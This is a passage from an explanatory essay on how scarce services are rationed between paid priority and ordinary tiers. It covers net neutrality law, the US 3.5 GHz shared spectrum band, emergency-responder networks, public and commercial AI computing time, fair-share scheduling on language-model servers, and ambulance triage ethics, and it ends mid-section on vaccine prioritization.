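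Economists call such products damaged goods. The engineer Jules Dupuit wrote in 1849 that French railways left the roofs off third-class carriages to stop passengers who could afford second class from traveling third, not to save the cost of the roofs. In 1996 Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described a cheaper IBM laser printer that was identical to the expensive one except for a component that halved its printing speed. They showed that damaging a product can benefit everyone. The last column of the table shows how. If the law banned poor service but did not require an ordinary tier, this provider would sell only fast service, and 60 people would get no service.

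In 2017 Verizon limited video quality on its phone plans, then offered to lift the limit for $10 a month. Carriers say such limits save capacity, but an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the motive or whether, as Dupuit described, the company is making the basic service worse so that customers will pay for the better one.

A shop that damaged its cheaper goods would lose customers to its rivals, but internet providers face less of this pressure. *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the wires into people's homes are a bottleneck and that in many areas one company has a natural monopoly over them. A website or anyone else who wants to reach a provider's customers has to go through that provider, because only the customers can choose a different one.

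A flat fee for a fast lane would also weigh more heavily on small senders. If the fee were $100,000 a month, a video company with 10 million viewers would pay one cent per viewer, while a new rival with 10,000 viewers would pay $10. A fee per gigabyte would be more even, but the new company may not have any revenue yet. And if every sender pays, none gets ahead of the others, as with Gershkov and Winter's 100 customers, who all bought priority.

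### The case for selling priority on a network

A minute's wait at a junction is the same for every driver, but a delay of a few milliseconds is a problem for some data packets and not for others. People on a phone call start to talk over each other when the delay exceeds about a fifth of a second. A video player stores several seconds of footage in advance, and a software update can wait until night. Sending the call's packets first makes the call usable and barely affects the update.

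This argument supports giving calls priority more clearly than it supports charging for it, since a provider could put all calls first for free. But if priority is free, every app developer has a reason to label packets urgent, and encryption stops the provider from checking the labels. Charging discourages false labels, just as it discourages drivers from exaggerating their hurry.

Providers also argue that the revenue would pay for faster networks, but the effect on investment is uncertain. Although more revenue makes it easier to expand the network, new capacity shortens the queues, which reduces what people will pay to skip them. The economists Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim showed in 2010 that the second effect can outweigh the first, in which case a provider allowed to sell priority invests less than one that isn't.

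The United States has managed without federal neutrality rules since 2018, and opponents of such rules point out that the pay-to-play internet campaigners predicted did not appear. The promised benefits did not appear either, and the research firm Omdia found no surge of innovative offers between 2017 and 2024. But providers had reasons to hold back in those years. Several states had their own rules, and *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, suggests that national carriers may follow those rules everywhere for convenience. A federal ban could also have returned after any election. Because providers in this lightly regulated market expected more regulation, the period is weak evidence about what they would do if they knew that no rules were coming.

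David Choffnes of Northeastern University and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of tests from a phone app and reported in 2019 that US carriers slowed video from certain services at all hours, even when the networks were not busy. Some of the slowing began while federal net neutrality rules were in force. Nobody had paid for priority in these cases, but they suggest that a provider will sometimes hold back service even when it has capacity to spare.

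### American law since 2005

The FCC, the US communications regulator, issued voluntary neutrality guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008. According to Perkins Coie, an appeals court overturned that order in 2010 because the guidelines had never gone through formal rulemaking. In 2014 the same court rejected the FCC's first set of rules because the FCC could not impose a phone company's duties on providers it had not classified as phone companies. The FCC reclassified the providers in 2015 and banned blocking, slowing and paid prioritization.

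Under President Trump, the FCC voted in 2017 to repeal the ban but kept a rule requiring providers to disclose how they manage traffic. The Biden administration's FCC voted in 2024 to restore the ban, but courts suspended the order before most of it took effect. On January 2, 2025, three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck the order down.

The judges decided the case on the wording of a statute and did not consider whether paid prioritization is harmful. According to *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, they held that broadband lets people retrieve information stored elsewhere, which makes it an "information service" that the FCC can't regulate like a telephone line. Six months earlier the Supreme Court had told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the judges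 gave the FCC's view little weight. Public Knowledge replies that people have long phoned automated lines for the weather or their bank balance, so the same reasoning would free phone companies from regulation too. It and its allies still chose not to go to the Supreme Court because they feared a worse ruling that would apply nationwide.

State law now matters most. California and Washington regulate every provider within their borders, while Colorado, Maine, Oregon and Vermont impose conditions on providers with state contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

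California may also have to stop enforcing its net neutrality law. In November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion in federal money to bring broadband to 270,000 people, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). The grant's terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules and any rules that influence broadband prices. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that this restriction lasts 14 years. California is challenging the terms, so its providers can't yet be sure which rules they will face.

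### Europe's exception for specialized services

The European Union has required equal treatment of internet traffic since 2015, with an exception for *specialized services*, which run over the same network but get better treatment than ordinary internet access. *The EU Commission Is Gutting Net Neutrality* (epicenter.works, 2026) explains that a provider may sell such a service only if it technically needs the special treatment and doesn't harm the open internet. A link for remote surgery might qualify, but a faster lane for one film site would not, because films play well without it.

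This test addresses the damaged-goods problem, because a provider that let ordinary service decay to create the need for a fast lane would break the rule. But someone has to decide what a service needs, and European institutions are now arguing about who should decide.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would replace parts of the 2015 law. According to a European Parliament summary, the proposal fully keeps the principles of net neutrality, adds a procedure to clarify how they apply to innovative services, and requires providers to report on neutrality every two years. epicenter.works objects that the procedure would let the Commission bypass independent regulators in deciding which fast lanes to allow. It also objects that the proposal drops 18 of the 19 explanatory passages that judges and regulators have used to interpret the law.

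Mobile operators want the EU to cut back net neutrality rules further, while a coalition of internet rights, media and consumer groups wants no change, according to Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*.

Operators have also long wanted large websites to pay for the traffic they send. Such a fee would pay for delivery without giving anyone priority. By epicenter.works' count, more than 99% of the connections through which networks exchange traffic currently involve no payment. In a technology industry blog post, *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, Stecher (2026) accuses the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act of writing network fees into it.

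### What phone companies sell as slices

A 5G tower divides its airtime into slots of a millisecond or less and assigns each one to a phone. *Network slicing* lets the operator run several virtual networks on the same equipment, each with its own promised speed, delay or reliability. A slice can get priority for the slots or a fixed share of them.

Suppose a factory's network slice reserves a fifth of a cell tower's capacity. If other phones can use whatever the factory leaves idle, they lose capacity only while the factory is using its share. Otherwise, they have a fifth less capacity all the time. A contract that describes only what the factory gets won't show which arrangement applies.

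American carriers began selling such services while the law was changing. T-Mobile launched a slice for emergency services in 2024 and a business plan that uses slicing in 2025. Verizon added a video-calling slice to its most expensive phone plan in 2025. In 2024, AT&T began selling Turbo, a $7-a-month add-on that moves all of a customer's data into a higher priority class without a separate slice.

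Turbo resembles a faster household connection, since the customer pays and every app benefits. Verizon's slice favors one kind of app, which is closer to what neutrality rules were meant to prevent. The customer still pays, though, rather than the app's maker. Omdia expects the Sixth Circuit's ruling to ease operators' worries about slicing, but warns that plans favoring particular apps remain risky in states with their own neutrality laws. For example, it is unclear which state's law applies when a subscriber travels.

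### Auctioned frequencies

Phone companies need radio frequencies to provide service, and governments usually auction them. A US auction that ended in June 2026 raised $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026). The next large one is planned for July 2027, according to Winslow's *FCC Adopts Plan for C-Band Auction in July 2027* (2026). In Britain, the regulator hopes instead to divide one band, the upper 6 GHz, between mobile networks and Wi-Fi, according to Blackman's *Spectrum supercycle* (2026).

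The winner of a standard auctioned spectrum license can keep everyone else off its frequencies for years, usually even in places where it has built nothing. This exclusivity gives companies the certainty they need to invest in towers, but it leaves no ordinary tier, so people without a license have to use other frequencies.

The US 3.5 GHz band, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, has fifteen 10-megahertz channels for both paid and free users. The rules (eCFR, *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*) allow at most seven priority licenses in a county, each for one channel, so at least eight channels always remain for free users. No company may hold more than four of the licenses. Each license lasts ten years, and a holder that hasn't provided substantial service by then loses it permanently.

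Suppose a warehouse wants to run its own wireless network in the free tier. The automated coordinator deals with its base station in four steps:

1. The station reports its position to within 50 meters, its antenna height, its owner and the tier it is asking for.
2. The coordinator works out which channels higher-ranked users occupy nearby. Those users include naval radar, some satellite stations and the holders of priority licenses.
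3. It assigns the station a channel and a maximum power, and only then may the station transmit.
4. It can later order the station to change channel, reduce power or stop, and the station has 60 seconds to comply.

License holders go through the same steps. They may ask for a particular channel but have no right to it. They have paid for protection from interference. The coordinator calculates the area where the signal from each of their working stations meets a set strength, and limits the combined interference that other users cause there. Free users can use the channel outside that area. If a station loses contact with the coordinator for seven days, it loses its protected area until it reconnects.

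If companies buy all seven licenses in a county but build only in the main town, a free user in the town has 80 megahertz, and a farm far outside it may have all 150. A license holder can't make the free tier worse by leaving its channels unused. Free users can still crowd their own tier, though, because they have no protection from one another.

Federal users outrank both groups and can preempt them. Private companies run sensors that detect radar. After a detection, the coordinator has 300 seconds to confirm that each affected station has stopped transmitting or moved to another free channel.

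### How the free tier has fared

The number of active stations in the band roughly tripled between April 2021 and July 2024, to 400,403, according to NTIA's *Summary and Acknowledgements*, a federal analysis of the coordinators' records. By then, 71.4% of stations used only the free tier, and 82.2% of those on paid channels also had a free one. This overlap helps explain how nearly all of the band's radios can use the free tier while many companies pay for licenses.

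Preemption seems to have done little damage. In 2021, counties exposed to it used an average of 1.2 fewer channels than other counties, and by July 2024 the gap had fallen to 0.12. A change to the system that summer further reduced the reach of preemption. The OnGo Alliance (2025), an industry group that promotes the band, says 97% of the continental United States is outside the zones where preemption can happen.

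These figures show that a free tier can grow for years beside a paid one. They are weaker evidence of its quality, because they count stations and channels instead of measuring speed or interference. In 41% of counties, all fifteen channels were in use by 2024. In a filing to the FCC, the Open Technology Institute (2024) noted strong support for letting users see where nearby stations are, which frequencies they have, and where the license holders' protected areas end. Coordinators must give the public an area's totals on request, but may not disclose individual stations without the owner's permission.

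The free tier also depends on the FCC keeping the current rules. Neenan reports that supporters of the band fear the agency will auction part of it or allow much stronger signals. Stronger signals would help large carriers cover more ground with each tower but would cause more interference for small networks nearby.

### Firefighters on a crowded network

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics get priority on phone networks because of their jobs. In 2012 Congress created FirstNet, a national network for them that AT&T now runs. Each connection on such a network has a rank and two settings. One setting determines whether it can push out a lower-ranked connection when a tower is full, and the other determines whether a higher-ranked connection can push it out. A firefighter's phone can push out someone's video stream, but not an ordinary person's call to 911.

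Emergency agencies pay for the service, but a bank can't get the same rank by offering more money. Commanders can also raise a user's rank for the length of an incident, based on needs that no one could have judged in advance when selling a subscription.

In 2018, Verizon slowed the data connection of a California fire department's command vehicle to about 1/200 of its normal speed because the department had used up its monthly allowance. The department was fighting what was then the largest wildfire in the state's history, and Verizon staff told it to buy a more expensive plan. The company later admitted that it should have lifted the limit at once, and blamed a mistake in customer support. In 2019, an appeals court largely upheld the FCC's repeal of net neutrality but ordered the agency to consider the effect on public safety.

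Even when priority depends on the user's role, the operator still has some reason to neglect ordinary service. Carriers compete to sell priority service to public agencies, and a guaranteed connection is worth more when the ordinary network is congested. But agencies are a small part of carriers' business, so carriers would gain little by annoying all their other customers.

### Which safeguards help

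A minimum standard for the ordinary tier addresses the temptation to neglect it most directly. In the example with 100 customers, the provider would drop that tier unless it were also required to offer it. The standard also has to keep up with what people need. The FCC's benchmark for broadband download speed rose from 25 megabits a second in 2015 to 100 by 2024. A standard fixed in 2015 would have let a provider put all its later improvements into the paid tier. The 3.5 GHz band avoids some of this problem by reserving a share of its frequencies for free users, who can make better use of them as equipment improves. The band's growth is the best evidence for a minimum standard, though there is no similar band without one to compare it with.

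If one body sells priority and another allocates the resource, the allocator has no financial motive to neglect users who don't pay for priority. In the 3.5 GHz band, the government sells the licenses and private coordinators assign the channels. The coordinators may charge users a reasonable fee, which the FCC can review on request, but they earn nothing extra when users who haven't bought a license have a bad connection. Users who dislike one coordinator's fees can switch to another, although Federated Wireless already has most of the market and Google is leaving it in 2027. The two roles would be much harder to separate at an internet provider, because the company that sells the fast lane also owns the router. A city that sells priority at traffic lights could separate them more easily by giving the revenue to an agency that doesn't control the lights.

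Publishing performance is the cheapest of these measures, and in the United States it is the only federal one left for internet providers, which must still disclose how they manage traffic and label their plans. The tests by Choffnes and colleagues suggest that outsiders can detect when a provider slows particular services. Neglect would be harder for them to prove, because a link that the provider never upgraded looks the same as one that filled up unexpectedly. To distinguish the two, a regulator would need figures on how full the links are and what the provider spends on each tier. Customers with only one provider can't do much with the information, so publication works best alongside an enforced standard.

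## How scarce AI computing time is shared out

Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A research group that needs hundreds of GPUs for a month can pay a company or apply to a public program, which is free but rejects many applicants. Both offer time on much the same machines, but the public program ranks applicants mainly by merit and the company ranks them by payment.

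### Free time for researchers

Public programs count what they give in GPU hours, meaning one chip for one hour. The UK's program runs two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. That is enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Officials choose among the applicants in four steps:

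1. They check that each project is eligible and within the call's scope. The priorities include fusion energy, medical research and new materials.
2. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. Officials reject the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline. Applicants never score proposals that compete directly with their own, so they gain nothing by marking others down.
3. Officials use the reviews to sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets time first and the middle tier gets what is left, with a partial lottery where there isn't enough for everyone.
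4. Officials make the final decision. They may later pause a project to make room for an urgent national need, which is a form of preemption.

Companies get the computing free too, but it can make up only part of a project's costs. The limit is 70% for a small company's feasibility study and 35% for a medium-sized company's product development. A small company that receives £700,000 worth of computing for a feasibility study must therefore spend at least £300,000 of its own money, and can't take part without it.

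Canada holds a yearly competition for time on its national research computers. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the computers, more than 100 volunteer academics score new applications for scientific quality, feasibility and efficient use of the machines, and staff check the technical details. The size of a GPU award also depends on the field, the size of the research group and its past use of GPUs. The table gives GPU time in the Alliance's own unit, which adjusts for the power of each chip.

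| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests met | 21% | 31% |

The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity in 2025. Any researcher with an account can use idle machines without entering the competition, but award holders' jobs get higher priority. Canada therefore has a priority tier and an ordinary tier, as a toll road does, but researchers enter the priority tier by merit rather than by paying.

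These figures probably overstate the shortage. The Alliance says most applicants request more GPU time than they use, because they find their needs hard to estimate. Applicants also have a reason to ask for too much, since a group that expects to receive a third of its request can ask for three times what it needs.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024. It reviews proposals from researchers and teachers and gives successful applicants free time on federal supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. Its first call for proposals favored work on making AI safe and trustworthy. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will run the program's new operations center. In August 2026 the National Science Foundation, which leads the program, also announced in a press release $100 million for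 state and regional computing hubs. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who rely on such machines and the cost of the hardware are both growing faster than public investment.

British demand has also grown. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that a government-commissioned evaluation found enough capacity for everyone in the program's first phase, when 43 universities ran 414 projects. The evaluation also found signs that demand was nearing capacity, partly because the government had opened a route for start-ups. That route drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GPUs, could supply at most 48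 million GPU hours a year even if it served only start-ups.

### Faster service for a higher price

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The table lists the waiting times Google gives for its tiers alongside the cost of one request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The cost is for 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output at the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

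| Tier | Google's stated wait | Google's price | Sample request at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Up to 24 hours | Half the standard price | 7.5 cents |
| Flex | 1 to 15 minutes (a target) | Half the standard price | 7.5 cents |
| Standard | Seconds to minutes | Standard | 15 cents |
| Priority (Google) or Fast (OpenAI) | Seconds | 75 to 100% above standard | 30 cents |

Google may drop flex requests, but not priority ones, when its machines are busy. By default, it limits each customer's priority traffic to 0.3 times the standard allowance. OpenAI may move customers out of the fast tier if their traffic rises too quickly. Both companies then handle the extra requests at standard speed and charge the standard price. These limits keep the faster tiers from getting crowded.

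Paying more does not always buy a guarantee. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says the company does not promise a particular speed for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* says large customers who want more certainty can reserve a number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days. Mistral's *Priority Tier* puts buyers' requests ahead of standard traffic when demand is high. Anthropic still gives priority to customers with existing commitments but no longer sells new ones, according to its *Service tiers*.

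In June 2026 Google rationed commercial customers' use of its Gemini models because it lacked capacity, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. Even Meta, a very rich customer, could not get all the computing it wanted, and the limits hit it harder than most. Meta, which had used Gemini to help remove scams and harmful posts, told staff to use tokens more sparingly and moved work to a model of its own.

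The shortage was not universal. Some AI developers have since tried to rent out servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. One company can have idle chips while another turns customers away, particularly when companies sign long contracts before they know how much computing they will need.

### How a server divides its time

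A server that runs a language model works on a batch of requests together and adds new ones from the queue as others finish and free up memory. Most servers take requests in order of arrival, which lets heavy users crowd out others, as *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time and each takes a second. If one user sends 60 requests at noon and another sends one just afterward, the second user waits a minute. First come, first served treats the 61 requests equally, but it gives one person 60 turns before the other gets any. John and Millum defend queues on the assumption that each person takes one place in line.

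Many companies limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company's caps are partly meant to share resources fairly. But a fixed cap wastes capacity when few people are using the system. If the limit in the example were ten requests a minute, a lone user would leave the server idle for 50 seconds of every minute.

Sheng and colleagues instead count the tokens each user has received and always serve the waiting user with the lowest count. In the example, the first user's count rises after one request, so the second user goes next and waits about a second. The server adds to the count as it produces each token, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens because they take more work. If two users always have requests waiting, the difference between what they receive stays below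 a fixed limit, however long they compete.

The same count can create a paid tier. After each request, the server adds

(a × input tokens + b × output tokens) ÷ weight

to the user's count, where a and b reflect the cost of each kind of token. A larger weight makes the count rise more slowly, so that user's turn comes around more often.

Suppose Pia pays for a weight of 4 and Finn, who uses the free tier, has a weight of 1. Every request takes one second and counts as 1,000 tokens, which are divided by the user's weight, so each request adds 250 to Pia's count and 1,000 to Finn's. Both always have more requests waiting, and Pia wins ties.

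| Second | User served | Pia's count afterward | Finn's count afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pia | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | Finn | 250 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Pia | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Pia | 750 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Pia | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pattern then repeats, so Pia gets four-fifths of the server and Finn gets one-fifth. If Pia always went first, Finn would get nothing for as long as she had requests waiting.

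If Pia stops for a minute, Finn gets the whole server and his count climbs to 61,000. Pia's count is still 1,000 when she returns. She could then make 240 requests in a row before her count caught up with Finn's, which would shut him out for four minutes. To prevent this, Sheng and colleagues raise a returning user's count to the lowest count among the users already waiting. Pia's count becomes 61,000, and the four-to-one split resumes at once. Users can't save unused turns for a busier day, as they can with karma credits.

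Finn's share still depends on how many other people pay. With ten busy users and nobody paying, each gets 10% of the server. If one pays for a weight of 4, that user gets 31% and the others get 7.7% each. If five pay, they get 16% each and the others get 4% each. If all ten pay, each gets 10% again, like Gershkov and Winter's 100 identical customers. An operator that wants to protect the free tier has to reserve a share of the server for the whole group, because a fixed weight for each free user isn't enough.

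### What newer systems measure

Two users can receive the same number of tokens but wait very different lengths of time. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a request's tokens for less if the request takes a long time. With its settings, a total of ten seconds of waiting and processing halves the count. A second count tracks how much of the hardware each user's requests occupy, and the server serves the user with the lowest weighted sum of the two counts. Wei and colleagues report that, compared with a plain token counter, answers began up to 60% sooner and fairness was 13% higher. The second figure is harder to interpret because fairness has no natural unit.

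Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, object that a token counter evens out shares over time but can still leave someone with a long wait on a particular request. A heavy user can also push other people's stored work out of the server's memory, and the server then has to fetch or recompute it. Their system sets a deadline for every token. If a user who stays within a fair share would get a token after d seconds on a private slice of the machine, the shared machine must deliver it within

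d + δ seconds

where the operator chooses δ, the longest acceptable delay. In a test with one heavy user and a δ of one second, the other user's answer began after 3.2 seconds. On a widely used system without such protection it took 66 times as long, or about three and a half minutes. A token counter reduced that to 28 times as long, according to the paper's table, though its text puts the counter's improvement at only about 25%.

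AI agents make many requests in a row to finish one task, so small delays add up. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure how much longer an agent's task takes than it would on an empty machine, then adjust for how many agents are sharing. Suppose three agents share one machine and a task that would take ten minutes alone takes 30. Its slowdown is 3, which is what equal sharing would produce, so its adjusted score is 1. If it took an hour, the score would be 2. Their system gives priority to agents that have fallen behind. It cut the 99th-percentile adjusted score, which only the worst-treated 1% exceed, by an average of 44.4%, while the machines did 92% to 127% as much work as under the leading alternative.

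All of these measures depend on what counts as one user. Lee and colleagues give each independent agent an equal share, so a person who starts ten agents gets ten shares. A token counter has the same weakness if one person can open several accounts.

### When users set their own priority

Someone also has to choose the weights. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, used to let its researchers label their own jobs as high or low priority for free. About 150 people share its thousands of GPUs, and demand at any moment is two to three times the supply. Eventually the researchers marked every job high priority, according to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*. Some also ran jobs that did nothing, to hold GPUs until they needed them. Supporters of paid priority expect this kind of exaggeration, and here it happened among colleagues.

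Ai2 tried to solve this without charging money. It first gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a team had nothing ready to run. In its new system, managers give each project a share of GPU time based on how valuable they expect its work to be, and other teams can use whatever is idle. This limits exaggeration by capping what each team can claim, much as a karma balance does. But it relies on managers who know the projects well enough to judge between them, so a public program that serves thousands of strangers has to use reviewers instead.

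### Is computing a public utility?

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in 2024 that governments should apply the tools of utility law to AI because so few companies control the chips, data centers and leading models. These tools include a duty to serve customers on equal terms and a publicly run alternative. Their argument does not support free service, because households pay for their electricity and utility rules mainly stop a monopoly from refusing to serve them or charging too much.

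A better argument for free computing is that research benefits people who do not pay for it. A university's offer for GPU time depends on the size of its grant, but most of the value of a new drug or battery material may go to the public. Salmon cites a government-commissioned estimate that British spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. Estimates like this depend heavily on guesses about what researchers would have achieved without the money.

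Opponents can reply that suppliers can build more data centers and that customers can switch companies, as Meta partly did. Light use is also cheap without a free tier. A million input tokens cost $10 with GPT-6 Astra but 20 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable OpenAI model. A government that wants to help researchers could give them money and let them choose between computing, staff and equipment, which is how many economists would answer Tobin.

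Google's limits on Meta show a weakness in that reply, because money is less useful when a supplier has nothing left to sell at its posted price. Grants would also raise prices in a shortage, so part of the subsidy would go to the companies that own the chips. The case for free public computing is therefore strongest for large research projects with widely shared benefits, and weakest for ordinary use that people can already afford.

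### Whether merit review favors established applicants

Free programs that select by merit also exclude some people. The UK's 2026 call and the UK government's earlier *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) both list previous GPU use among their criteria. The 2026 call also requires academic project leaders to be lecturers or the equivalent, which rules out many younger researchers. Canada considers past use and group size. Suppose two researchers have equally good ideas, but only one belongs to a laboratory with its own GPUs. She can show a record of using them, so she is more likely to win public time, which gives her a stronger record for the next round.

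It makes sense to ask about experience, because someone who has never run a large job may waste thousands of hours, and past use helps reviewers spot inflated requests. Newcomers can still get computing time in both countries. Canadians can build up a record by using idle machines, and first-time users in Britain can get up to 10,000 GPU hours through a separate route, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is a fifth of the smallest award in the main call.

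The rules show how a bias could arise, but not how large it is. Research grants provide better evidence. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but the winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years, partly because the losers applied less often. If computing awards work the same way, a small difference in an early score could decide who has access for years. The UK's partial lottery weakens this effect by choosing at random among some applicants with similar scores, but they must first pass a review that counts previous use.

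## Why emergency dispatch excludes payment, and where money still counts

Dispatchers rank ambulance callers by how much harm waiting would do. Callers don't bid for an ambulance, and nobody reviews their past records the way public computing programs review applicants'. Money still affects how many ambulances there are, where they are stationed and who gets a bill afterward.

### From a phone call to a vehicle

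The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *2026 High Risk Re-Review* (2026), an audit of the city's fire department, describes how a medical call leads to a vehicle:

1. The police usually answer the 911 call and transfer it to the fire department.
2. A call taker finds out where the patient is and what kind of emergency it is. If it is medical, the nearest available ambulance sets off at once.
3. The call taker keeps asking questions with the help of triage software, and sorts the call into one of three levels.
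4. For Level 1, the most serious, the department also sends a fire engine, whose crew can begin treatment. The engine should arrive within six and a half minutes of its dispatch, and an ambulance with advanced equipment within 12.
5. Level 2 patients should get an advanced ambulance within 15 minutes, and Level 3 patients a basic one within 25.

Many services use a more detailed set of codes with six levels, from Omega for the mildest cases to Echo for the most urgent. The *Standard Response Matrix for First Responders* from Greenville County EMS in South Carolina lists a superficial animal bite as 3-A-4 (A for Alpha) and one kind of call about a patient in arrest as 4-D-1 (D for Delta). According to the IAED Journal, a professional academy maintains the codes, but each local agency decides which vehicles to send for them based on its resources. The same code can therefore bring a different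 response in the next county.

Order of arrival matters mainly where dispatchers have no information about need. They can't judge a call before answering it, so it makes sense to answer calls in the order they come in. If two calls have the same code and only one ambulance is free, the earlier call is the natural choice. If the codes differ, the more urgent call goes first, although distance also matters because dispatchers look for the nearest suitable vehicle.

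### When triage principles disagree

Suppose Ada and Ben need the same ambulance. Ada's heart has stopped. She has a 10% chance of surviving if the crew goes to her first and no chance if it goes to Ben first. Ben is bleeding badly. He has a 90% chance of surviving if the crew goes to him first and a 50% chance if it goes to Ada first.

| Principle | Ada's chance | Ben's chance | Expected survivors |
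|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first (Ada) | 10% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Most benefit first (Ben) | 0% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Equal chances (coin toss) | 5% | 70% | 0.75 |

*Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) suggests that doing the most good overall may be the most compelling justification for triage. That favors Ben. The paper also considers John Rawls's principle that institutions should do as much as possible for the worst off, but it isn't obvious how to apply it here. Ada has the worse prospects, so perhaps she should go first. But the ethicist Gerald Winslow argues that if people didn't know which patient they would be, they would want the best chance of avoiding death. In this example, they would choose to treat Ben first, which raises their chance of survival from 30% to 45%.

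In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) reject treating the sickest first, because it ignores how much treatment will help and assumes the shortage will soon end. They also reject first come, first served, which they think favors the well-off and well-connected. They would combine several other principles, including the number of lives saved, the years of life gained, the patient's age and a lottery.

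The objection to treating the sickest first is strongest for organ transplants, where the shortage lasts for years. An ambulance may be free again within the hour, so the patient who goes second usually still gets help. A dispatcher on the phone also can't reliably tell a 10% chance of survival from a 50% one. Both points support sending help to the most urgent patient first on an ordinary day. In a disaster, when the shortage lasts longer, the argument for saving the most lives is stronger.

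A ranking that leaves out payment can still be biased. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines considered patients' "social worth", and critics objected that they favored parents and churchgoers. In the American Medical Association's ethics code, *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022) now rules out social worth as a criterion and gives first priority to patients whom treatment would save from premature death or an extremely poor outcome.

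### Why callers can't pay to go first

Persad and colleagues dismiss ability to pay in one sentence, as not a plausible way to allocate scarce life-saving treatment. Many people who accept toll lanes would agree. The reasons they might give can be tested on two less urgent cases: a patient with a booked ride from a hospital to a nursing home, and a caller with a cut hand that needs stitches but is not dangerous.

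One reason to exclude payment is that delay can cause severe and permanent harm. The San Diego audit cites the American Heart Association's figure that survival from cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without treatment. A rebate can compensate someone for a few minutes' delay at a junction, but not a patient who dies waiting. This reason doesn't apply to the booked ride unless the ambulance is needed for an emergency, and it applies to the cut hand only if the call taker has missed something serious.

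Callers are also in no position to bid. Some patients are unconscious, and a stranger who calls for them can't say what they would pay. San Diego aims to finish processing a call within a minute, which leaves little time for an auction. These are objections only to bidding during the call, since people could buy priority in advance, as they buy insurance. The nursing home could easily compare prices for the booked ride, and so could many people with a cut hand.

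A third possible reason is that dispatchers can observe need fairly well without prices. Software at a junction can't distinguish a late job applicant from a shopper, but a call taker can ask whether a patient is awake and breathing. This works best for the most serious cases. Two people with similar cuts will get the same code even if waiting would cost one of them a day's wages. A price could reveal that difference, but what each person would pay also depends on how much money they have.

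Finally, an emergency service may express the idea that everyone's life matters equally. If a rich patient could buy an ambulance ahead of a poor one in greater danger, the service would contradict that idea even if it paid the poor patient's family afterward. This objection is weak for the booked ride, which is mostly transport. Seattle already sends some 911 callers to the hospital by Uber, more than 1,000 times a year, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). For the cut hand, the objection is much the same as for any queue-jumping.

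The severity of the harm and equal concern for lives are the strongest reasons to exclude payment, and both weaken when no life is at risk. A service could sell better times for booked rides if it could still divert the vehicle to an emergency. Selling priority among minor injuries is riskier, because call takers sometimes mistake a serious injury for a minor one and because the operator might profit from keeping waits long for people who don't pay.

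### When economists combine priority groups with prices

Governments faced a similar choice with Covid-19 vaccines. In December 2020, nobody was seriously proposing to sell early doses to the highest bidders, according to Axios (*An economic tradeoff everyone agrees on*, 2020). Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues asked whether a government that wanted to do the most good should ever use prices (*An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization*, 2023).

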